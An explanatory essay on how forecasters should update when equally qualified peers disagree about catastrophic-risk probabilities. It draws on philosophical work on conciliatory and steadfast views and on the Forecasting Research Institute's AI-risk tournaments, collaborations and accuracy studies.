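# Conciliatory versus steadfast updating when experts disagree about risk forecasts

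## The choice a forecaster faces when an equal disagrees

The epistemology of disagreement is the study of what a person should believe after learning that someone equally well placed to judge believes something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), philosophers as a group began to work on it rigorously only in this century. Forecasters face the same problem, but they state their beliefs as probabilities, so they can see exactly how far apart they are.

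Suppose two forecasters, A and B, each estimate the probability that a certain catastrophe will happen within a fixed period. A puts it at 20% and B at 2%. Both have read the same reports with the same care, and each respects the other's work. When they exchange estimates, neither learns anything new about the catastrophe itself, but each learns that someone equally capable looked at the same material and reached an estimate ten times higher or lower. Each can move toward the other's estimate or keep their own. Real groups of forecasters have differed by about as much on the probability of catastrophe from AI.

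### Peers and their options

Philosophers call A and B *epistemic peers* if they have equally good evidence, have considered the question with equal care, and are equal in the abilities that help to answer it (Douven and Kelp 2011, *Truth Approximation, Social Epistemology, and Opinion Dynamics*). Peerhood is relative to a question, so B could be a much better forecaster of elections than A and still be only A's peer on this catastrophe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the relevant factors include background knowledge, time spent, distraction and bias, and an advantage on one can make up for a weakness on another. The encyclopedia notes that exact peers are rare, if they exist at all, but suggests that the right response is probably the same in the more common case where neither party has good reason to think either of them is better placed.

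Much of the debate concerns peers after *full disclosure*, when they have shared all their relevant evidence as well as their conclusions. If they have exchanged only their forecasts, A can still suspect that B's 2% reflects a safeguard she doesn't know about. Full disclosure rules out that explanation, leaving only a difference in how they weighed the same evidence.

The reports are direct evidence about the catastrophe, while B's 2% bears on whether A read them well. Philosophers call this second kind *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well you or others have judged the direct evidence. Justin, in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, gives two other examples: learning of a common cognitive bias and discovering that you have taken a drug that distorts reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Disagreement* describes a detective who reaches a conclusion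 after working through the night. His lack of sleep has no bearing on who committed the crime, and a well-rested colleague with the same file could ignore it, but it gives the detective a reason to doubt his own conclusion.

On the *conciliatory view*, when you learn that a peer disagrees, you should move toward the peer's estimate or become less confident in your own. A should come down from 20% and B should come up from 2%. The strongest version is the *equal weight view*, which counts a peer's estimate as much as your own. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* gives the simplest reading, in which each party adopts the plain average of the two probabilities, so A and B both move to 11%. On the *steadfast view*, A may keep her 20% and B his 2%, though the view need not require everyone to hold firm.

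Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, arranges the positions on a spectrum from steadfast to conciliatory, by how much weight they require a person to give a peer's opinion. If A and B each give two thirds of the weight to their own estimate and one third to the other's, A lands at 14% and B at 8%, so both have conciliated but still disagree. Kelly also separates views on which A and B could both be reasonable in keeping their original estimates from views on which at most one of them could be, for instance because only one of them read the evidence correctly at first.

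The published case closest to A and B is in Christensen (2007). *Epistemology of Disagreement* imagines two meteorologists with the same training, the same data and equally good records. One arrives at a 55% chance of rain and the other at 45%. Christensen thinks it obvious that each should revise. He holds that you should come close to splitting the difference when you have excellent reason to think that your own error would explain the disagreement as well as the other person's would.

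Equal weight can also be made precise without averaging, and Elga, one of the view's main defenders, does not adopt averaging as a general rule. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) starts from a question A could have answered before she looked at the evidence: if B and I end up disagreeing under conditions like these, how likely is it that I will be the one who is right? Once they disagree, her confidence that she is right should match her answer. If B is her peer, the answer is 50%. If she also learns that B was working in a heat that muddles him, it might be 80%.

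This works well when the dispute has a right answer that one party has found, such as which horse won a race. It fits A and B less well, because the catastrophe will either happen or not, and neither outcome will make "20%" or "2%" the right answer. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What is the “equal weight view”?*, examined the most obvious readings of the view within Bayesian probability theory, the standard account of how evidence should change degrees of belief, and found them untenable. So 11% is a convenient benchmark for equal weight, but the view doesn't strictly entail it.

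### Three meanings of "splitting the difference"

The phrase covers three different procedures, and people who argue about it are sometimes arguing about different ones.

One procedure is to average two quantities. In an example from Douven and Kelp, an optimist expects recovery from the financial crisis to begin in 2012, a pessimist expects it no earlier than 2016, and the two settle on 2014. A and B could do this if someone had asked them for the year of the catastrophe or the number of deaths. The compromise is an answer that neither of them held before.

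The midpoint between two answers is sometimes plainly wrong. Christensen describes five people dividing a restaurant bill evenly. He works out in his head that each share is $43, and a friend who is just as good at mental arithmetic gets $45. Nobody should conclude that the share is $44, because neither calculation supports that figure. Christensen recommends roughly equal confidence in $43 and $45. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says more generally that the peers split their attitudes and leave the content of the claims alone. With probabilities, this means averaging the two people's confidence in the same claim, so peers at 0.7 and 0.3 both move to 0.5. This procedure takes A and B to 11%.

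The remaining procedure is to lower one's confidence or suspend judgment. This is natural when one expert believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has assigned a probability. It soon fails in other cases, such as Kelly's example of an atheist who meets an agnostic. Suspending judgment would mean that the atheist adopts the agnostic's view, whereas equal weight requires both to move. If the agnostic gives God's existence a probability of 0.5 and the atheist gives it 0.1, both should move to 0.3.

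A and B are even worse off. If suspending judgment meant retreating to 50%, both would end up far above A's original figure, a direction neither has argued for. They would do better to adopt a range, perhaps "somewhere from 2% to 20%", without favouring any point inside it. Christensen mentions such ranges as one way to describe the rational response to thin evidence.

A range can be an honest summary but give little help to someone who has to act on it. Suppose a shelter is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%. A, at 20%, would build it, and B, at 2%, would not. If both moved to 11%, both would build it. A range of 2% to 20% doesn't settle whether to build, and while the question is unsettled, there is no shelter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same observation about a doctor deciding between surgery and medication. She can suspend judgment about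 which is better, but while she does, she has in effect chosen not to operate.

### Odds and the Brier score

Comparing forecasts often involves converting probabilities to odds. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A's forecast of 0.20 gives odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. B's forecast of 0.02 gives odds of 0.02 / 0.98, about 0.02, or 1 to 49.

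The *Brier score* measures a forecast's accuracy once the outcome is known. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across their forecasts. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Odds | Brier score if the catastrophe happens | Brier score if it does not |
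|---|---|---|---|
| A, 20% | 1 to 4 | 0.640 | 0.040 |
| Average, 11% | about 1 to 8 | 0.792 | 0.012 |
| B, 2% | 1 to 49 | 0.960 | 0.0004 |

When A and B move to 11%, each shifts by nine percentage points, but A's odds fall by about half while B's rise sixfold. Whether 11% is halfway therefore depends on the scale, which is one reason to doubt that the simple average is the right compromise. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg argue for a rule that does not combine 40% and 80% into 60%.

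The average of the two forecasts, 11%, never scores better than both of them, because one of them is always closer to the outcome. But its score is about 0.008 better than the mean of their two scores, whether or not the catastrophe happens. A reader who has no idea which forecaster to trust would therefore do better, on average, to use 11% than to pick one of the two by tossing a coin.

### One encounter or a standing policy

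So far we have treated the exchange between A and B as a single event, as most of the philosophical literature does. Douven and Kelp object to that restriction. They argue that any general answer to how peers should respond applies every time peers disagree. It is therefore a policy, and we can ask how well people who follow it do in the long run.

The best response to a single disagreement may not be the best policy for repeated ones. Suppose A and B forecast the same risk every quarter, and each receives fresh reports that contain errors. If they average their forecasts each time, their separate errors will partly cancel, but each will also keep absorbing the other's initial mistake. In the computer simulations that Douven and Kelp discuss, agents who average end up closer to the truth, while agents who follow only their own evidence get moderately close sooner. The better policy then depends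 on whether the user needs an accurate forecast or an early one, a question that doesn't arise if A and B compare forecasts only once.

Applying a rule repeatedly can also change its effect. When each forecaster gives their own estimate two thirds of the weight, A ends up at 14% and B at 8%. If they treat the remaining gap as a new disagreement and apply the rule again, they go to 12% and 10%, then to about 11.3% and 10.7%, and soon both are at 11%. The rule looked like a moderate alternative to equal weighting, but repeating it leads to the same forecast. No new evidence came in after the first exchange, and B's 8% already reflected A's opinion, so in the later rounds A was partly deferring to herself. Anyone who proposes an updating policy therefore has to specify what counts as a new disagreement.

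### Why long-range risks make this harder

Christensen's meteorologists know that they are peers because they have long records of scored forecasts. Kelly remarks that such records are much easier to get for weather than for metaphysics. For forecasts of rare catastrophes decades away, they are almost as hard to get as for metaphysics.

Waiting for the outcome does not help much in deciding between the two forecasts. If the period ends without a catastrophe, which A gave an 80% chance and B gave 98%, the evidence favours B by only about 1.2 to 1. Twelve unrelated risks, each at 20% on A's forecast and 2% on B's, would all have to pass without incident before the record favoured B by more than ten to one. A single catastrophe would favour A by ten to one, but by then it would be too late to use the forecast.

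A weather forecaster can count how often it rained on days like this one, but A and B also have few past events that resemble theirs, and they may well disagree about which ones do. Much of each estimate therefore rests on starting assumptions that the evidence hardly changes, and two people can reason without error from different assumptions to 20% and to 2%.

Even if both forecasters are rational, their disagreement may still give them reason to change their forecasts. Christensen has since said in an interview with 3:16 AM that disagreement matters chiefly because it casts doubt on your reliability, and only secondarily, if at all, on your rationality. Justin likewise defines peers by how well placed they are to be accurate. Accuracy seems the right standard for a risk forecast, because a person deciding about the shelter needs a number that is close to the truth, not just rational forecasters.

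### The order of the decisions

Elga splits the problem into rating an adviser's judgment and then deciding how to use the adviser's opinion given that rating. He offers no general method for the rating because he thinks judging a dentist and judging a weather forecaster are very different tasks.

Before either step, A and B should make sure they are forecasting the same thing. If A counts any event that kills a million people and B counts only human extinction, the gap may vanish without either changing their mind. If it remains, each should recheck their own reasoning and the other's. Douven and Kelp regard this re-examination as mandatory, but averaging as optional and sometimes a mistake. A should wait until then to ask whether B's knowledge and record entitle him to equal weight, whether a peer's disagreement is a reason to revise a forecast at all, and, if it is, which rule should determine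 the size of the revision. If A and B belong to a larger group that keeps meeting as noisy evidence comes in, the group also has to decide how far its members should average with one another, how long to keep both forecasts under consideration, and how soon it needs a number to act on.

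## Checking that the disagreement is about the risk itself

A's 20% and B's 2% are each the conclusion of a longer piece of reasoning. Before either changes their forecast, they should compare what they count as the catastrophe, when they take the period to end, what they assumed about the years in between, and what they have read.

### What to compare

The first step is to check whether the experts define their terms the same way. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on public debates about AI risk, separates definitional premises from factual, causal and moral ones to find where the two sides disagree.

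Different deadlines alone can produce a large gap between forecasts. Suppose B had the next decade in mind and A the next century. A steady risk of 2% per decade adds up to about 18% over a century, so their forecasts nearly agree. Unstated conditions can do the same. If A's 20% assumes that some dangerous technology arrives within the period, and she gives its arrival a 25% chance and sees little risk without it, her unconditional forecast is about 5%.

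Even the format of the answer can affect a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the studies of AI risk discussed below, surveyed members of the public about extinction. According to a reader's comment on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who answered in odds gave risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The odds format may have caused this, or the sample probabilities that went with it. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it would be smaller among experts and practised forecasters. A and B can guard against this effect by stating their forecasts both as percentages (20% and 2%) and as odds (1 in 5 and 1 in 50).

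Next, each expert lists the evidence behind their estimate and shares whatever the other hasn't seen, which brings them to full disclosure. If B raises his estimate to 6% after reading a report that only A had, he has responded to the report and not yet to A's opinion.

What remains is a difference in how they read the same material. To locate it, A and B look for *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. A good crux resolves long before the catastrophe would. Suppose they find a safety test whose result will be known in a few years:

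| | Chance of a bad result | Forecast after a bad result | Forecast after a good result | Forecast now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 11% | 1% | 2% |

Each forecaster's current forecast is the average of the forecasts they would make after a good result and after a bad one, weighted by how likely they think each result is. So on average, neither expects their own forecast to change, but A expects B's to move to 6% and B expects A's to move to 12%. A good result would halve the gap from 18 percentage points to 9. A bad one would widen it to 19 points, though A's forecast would then be less than three times B's instead of ten times.

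This test explains part of the disagreement, because A and B expect different results from it, but not all of it, because they would still disagree after either result. If they could find no test like this, they would have learned that their disagreement is about events too distant, or assumptions too basic, to be settled by any evidence they expect soon.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, counts 89 of them as superforecasters and 80 as experts. *Superforecasters* are people selected for their record of high accuracy on short-range questions. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects.

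Participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasons with teams of other forecasters. The institute rewarded accuracy and persuasion, but nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100. For dates after 2030 it therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, as Rose Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they were scored on the accuracy of those predictions. The institute paid bonuses to people who both predicted others well and wrote persuasive rationales.

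The tournament had separate questions on catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction, in which the population falls below 5,000. The median forecasts for AI are below, where "experts" means the 30 or so who specialised in AI.

| AI risk | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | Experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
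| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | Experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For catastrophe by 2100, the experts' figure is about six times the superforecasters', and for extinction it is about eight times. Comparing the experts on catastrophe with the superforecasters on extinction would give a gap of more than thirtyfold, mostly because the questions are worded differently. Such slips are easy to make. In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalled the medians for AI extinction as 6% and 1%, which are the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause.

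The same care applies to arguments. Some teams pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. This is a serious argument against extinction, but it has almost no bearing on whether a tenth of humanity might die. A forecaster who used it to lower both probabilities would have made a mistake that a list of evidence could reveal.

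The size of the disagreement also depended on conditions and deadlines. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and just over 20 experts answered follow-up questions about AI extinction. For extinction by 2100, with no conditions, the superforecasters' median was 0.225% and the experts' was 2%, a ninefold difference. The institute then asked both groups to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace all human labour or to transform the economy as much. The medians rose to 1% and 6%. When the deadline was also moved to 2200, they were 3% and 7%, so the experts' median was only a little over twice the superforecasters', but the gap had grown from just under 2 percentage points to 4. Part of the original disagreement was about whether and when powerful AI would arrive, but the two groups would still have disagreed about the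 risk if they had agreed on that.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. The institute's announcement also reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the money offered for persuading others.

The format may partly explain why the two groups failed to converge. One participant who commented on the announcement often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the details of the question. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated topics and had wanted to set up calls. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A reader could reasonably conclude that the groups still disagreed because they had never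 properly engaged with each other.

The researchers found surprisingly high agreement between the participants most and least worried about AI on 45 shorter-run indicators. This fits poorly with the explanation that the two groups could not follow each other's reasoning, because they might then be expected to disagree on those indicators too. A later report by the Forecasting Research Institute found that neither group did better overall on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

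### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The institute then tried a smaller project with much closer contact. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes one that ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven people who were concerned about AI. The concerned participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended them. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The participants read background material, made forecasts, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

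Everyone in the project was forecasting the same event, an *existential catastrophe* caused by AI by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Neither of the tournament's AI questions used that definition, so the project's results aren't directly comparable with the tournament's.

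Between the start and the end, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost all of it because the concerned side moved. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Those three were responding to new information about the world and could have moved just as far without meeting a sceptic, so the narrower gap is weaker evidence of conciliation than it first appears.

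Poor engagement explains the disagreement less convincingly here than in the tournament. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, during the project and in later surveys, which the institute counts as moderate evidence against mutual misunderstanding. Karger told Rodriguez that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement, although nobody has tried it.

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether ARC Evals, an independent body that tests AI models and is now called METR, would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation without human help. The institute calculated that, for the median pair of participants, learning the answer would shrink the gap by roughly 5% in expectation, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

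The sceptics' forecasts help to explain why the figure is so small. As Karger described it in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, they gave a positive finding only about a 1% chance. If the finding were positive, they would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to about 1%. That tenfold increase would close less than one percentage point of a gap of more than twenty. The same change would look large on a measure based on ratios.

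The institute also compared cruxes with an oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen. For at least half of each group, some question was worth 5 to 10% as much as the oracle. The institute illustrates this scale with a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a one-in-five chance. Her forecast drops to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. Such a question could matter a great deal to her without resolving most of the group's disagreement, because the sceptics may care about a different question or expect both sides to respond to the answer in the same direction.

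The wording of cruxes needs as much scrutiny as the wording of forecasts. A reader of the institute's summary asked what would count as a model avoiding deactivation "in the wild". Running spare copies on several commercial cloud services might be enough, or the model might have to break into secured computing clusters, which the reader thought much harder. Two people who had agreed to let this question settle part of their dispute could end up arguing in 2030 about whether it had been answered.

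If expectations about the next few years explain so little of the disagreement, most of it must come from longer-run expectations or more general beliefs. The institute found evidence for both. The two groups gave similar odds that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with the sceptics at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. They differed on how soon AI would far exceed humans in everything relevant, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

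The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or bring about very low human well-being. Karger takes this to mean that much of the dispute is about timing. The comparison can't establish that by itself, because the institute both allowed more time and counted more outcomes. An abstract on Wharton's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page gives some separate support for Karger's reading, reporting that the differences shrank as the questions moved from 2100 to 2500 and beyond.

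Different starting points lay behind the specific disputes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often gone extinct because a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents when humans reached them. This group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

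People who assign different probabilities to a risk may still favour the same action. One sceptic saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies. In the tournament, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the major risks. If A and B would both build the shelter at any probability above 1%, and both their estimates are higher than that, they don't need to agree on the number before building it.

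### A survey question with three readings

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public in repeated waves. One of its early questions shows how easily a disagreement can be about something other than the headline claim. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

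Respondents had instead been asked to estimate what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030, as titotal, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained after Yarrow Bouchard spotted the problem. A footnote described yet another question, about the probability that panellists would choose that scenario.

The differences are large even for someone who reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress was rapid and 20% of the time if it wasn't. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" should therefore be 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%. If the institute instead asks what percentage of panellists will choose "rapid", her best answer depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, which the panel uses, it is the average of the possible outcomes,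 about 35% in a similar example. Under absolute error, it is the median, about 20%. The same belief could therefore appear in the results as 20%, 23%, 35% or 36%.

The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to pick the rapid scenario. It defended the design by saying that researchers can score a prediction about the panel, whereas people may never agree on whether progress "really" was rapid. It also said that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that one question out of 18 didn't invalidate the rest. But the correction can't show what people meant by their answers, because at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question and nobody knows how many others did. titotal recommended asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding a separate question that can be scored.

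Even when a question is well worded, an average alone doesn't show how much experts disagree. A panel average of 11% could come from everyone answering 11%, or from half answering 20% like A and half answering 2% like B. Splitting the variance distinguishes these cases. If the outcome is counted as 1 when the catastrophe happens and 0 when it doesn't, the total variance at 11% is 0.11 × 0.89, or about 0.098. A's own uncertainty is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.160 and B's is 0.02 × 0.98, about 0.020, which average to 0.090. The remaining 0.008 comes from the difference between their forecasts.

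On this measure, disagreement between the two people accounts for less than 10% of the variation, and the rest is uncertainty within each person. Yet their forecasts differ tenfold, and they would make opposite decisions about a shelter that is worth building only if the risk is above 5%. For rare events, a disagreement can matter a great deal even when it accounts for a small share of the variance.

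The panel's forecasts of catastrophe from May and June 2026 avoid some of these problems by stating their conditions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the event is again the death of more than 10% of people within five years, with AI as the direct cause. The slow scenario has AI as a capable assistant to human workers, and the rapid one has it matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

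| AI catastrophe | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Two people who quote 2% and 10% could therefore both be reporting the panel's median for 2100 correctly. The rest of the disagreement was partly about the threshold, because some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before any event could kill a tenth of humanity.

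The tournament's question had no condition about progress, and a different set of experts answered it, so the gap between its 12% and these figures doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The scenarios also have critics. Bouchard objected to an earlier version of the slow scenario because it already included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, which Bouchard thought very unlikely by 2030. A forecaster who shares that view has to estimate the risk in scenarios that all seem far-fetched, including the slow one.

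Lowering the threshold can reverse which group looks more worried. In the same survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. We would expect the opposite if superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament reflected a general doubt that AI is dangerous.

### Why people may fail to converge

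Once A and B have checked definitions, shared their evidence and looked for cruxes, any remaining gap between their forecasts is a real disagreement about the risk. Even then, neither of them is clearly being unreasonable.

Karger and colleagues lean towards a psychological explanation. They say the lack of movement would be puzzling in ideal Bayesian reasoners, but is less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

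Both observations have other possible explanations. Honest people who start from different assumptions would also agree about the near future, where everyone sees the same data, and disagree about the more distant future. Someone whose colleagues mostly worry about AI might overestimate how worried other people are simply because those colleagues are an unrepresentative sample.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* recounts a theorem by Robert Aumann that shows why starting assumptions matter. If rational Bayesian agents have the same *priors*, meaning the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence, and if their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge among them, then those estimates must be identical. So if such agents keep disagreeing, they must have different priors or lack that common knowledge. The sceptics and the concerned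 group clearly brought different assumptions about how the world changes. The theorem doesn't establish whether a rational person may keep such an assumption after meeting capable people who reject it.

Steadfastness could also be a considered response. A sceptic who has examined a long theoretical argument and found it unreliable has a reason to give less weight to a forecast built on it. Some participants may also have conciliated before the study began. In 2020, Toby Ord published an estimate of 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, and a superforecaster who knew of it might already have raised his own forecast. If so, hearing the same view again from an expert would give him little reason to move further. Comparing initial and final medians can't distinguish him from someone who ignored the experts throughout. To do that, a study would have to ask each participant for both an *independent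 impression*, which leaves out other people's opinions, and an *all-things-considered forecast*, which takes them into account.

Limited movement is also common when researchers who disagree work together on other subjects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, and a single probability would not show that progress.

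The 2023 collaboration also produced a finding that is hard to explain by stubbornness alone. For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk over time. The institute thinks this is most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign that important new information had come to light. So they were willing to revise a forecast because of what other people believed, as long as they already trusted those people's reasoning.

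## Judging whether the dissenter deserves equal weight

Once A knows that the disagreement is real, she must decide how much to trust B's reasoning. She should base this on what she knew about him before she saw his 2% forecast. If she trusted him less because 2% seems too low to her, she would be using her own forecast as evidence for itself.

### What A can know about B beforehand

The best evidence would be B's record of scored forecasts on similar questions. Without one, A can ask how well B knows the field, how long he has spent on this question, how he came to work on it, and what he stands to gain from one answer or another.

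Neither experience nor incentives provide a simple measure of a dissenter's reliability. Someone who has studied a risk for ten years has encountered more of the arguments than a newcomer, but also has more to lose by changing sides. Incentives can also bias a forecast in either direction. A researcher may win more funding if the risk looks high, while a forecaster with a reputation for level-headedness may not want to sound alarmed.

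Selection into a field can bias its average even if everyone in it reasons well. Suppose a thousand people read the case for expecting a catastrophe, and their estimates average 5%. If only those who put the risk above 15% go on to work on it, the specialists' average will be above 15%. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, mentions such selection as a reason to be cautious about adopting the average view of people who have thought hard about AI risk.

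Superforecasters were also selected for their accuracy on short-range questions. If little changes on most such questions, this selection favours people who expect little to change. That expectation is useful for forecasting next year but could mislead them about 2100.

### The 2025 accuracy study

The 2022 tournament offers a test of what a short-range record is worth. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, on subjects including AI progress, nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

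Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. The first three rows are standard tests of language models, covering competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and the comprehension of long passages.

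| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they probably all happened because AI systems improved faster than either group expected. If A counts them as one piece of evidence, they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

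On climate technology, however, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, so A can't tell from the AI results whether the experts understood AI better or were just more optimistic about technology.

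Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Forecasters can do well on such questions by being cautious, so their scores are a poor test of whether they can recognise an exception. For example, if 20 independent events each have a 5% chance of happening, there is a 36% chance that none happens, in which case anyone who answered 0% every time would have a perfect Brier score.

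The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various long-term risks, none of them statistically significant. This is the most important result for A and B. The most accurate participants didn't consistently favour either side. If they had given especially low estimates, A would have had some reason to move toward B.

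This doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions, because nobody has the outcomes needed to test this. Thirty-eight questions also give a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls a correlation toward zero. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would be measured as 0.2.

A good record on short-range questions is weak evidence of skill on long-range ones. Suppose B scores one standard deviation better than A on short-range questions, and short-range skill correlates at 0.2 with long-range skill. A should expect B to be only 0.2 standard deviations better at forecasting the catastrophe. The 0.2 is invented, since nobody has been able to measure the real figure. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy is slow in this field and that good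 proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

### Whose record counts on AI risk

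In the tournament, everyone answered questions the organisers had set in advance. Most people influential on AI risk have no such record of forecasts, so their critics and defenders have to reconstruct one from old writings.

Garfinkel argued that people should give Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Yudkowsky and Bostrom did the most to develop and popularise the concern that AI could destroy humanity, and by 2022 Yudkowsky was expressing near-certainty that it would.

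Garfinkel cited several of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions as evidence. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he apparently thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement building superhuman AI with new insights and little computing power. Garfinkel pointed out that progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power and data.

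He admitted that he had cherry-picked these examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Reflecting on the post later, he conceded that he had done little to weigh the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's long experience, and so had under-supported his own main claim. He still thought the examples suggested a bias toward dramatic and overconfident forecasts.

Richard Ngo, another researcher in the field, objected that a mixed record is unavoidable for anyone who breaks new ground. He argued that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making big claims. He also thought that comparing records favours people who publish all-things-considered forecasts, which already draw on other people's views, over people who publish independent impressions. Readers who relied on such comparisons would then defer to people who were themselves deferring to others.

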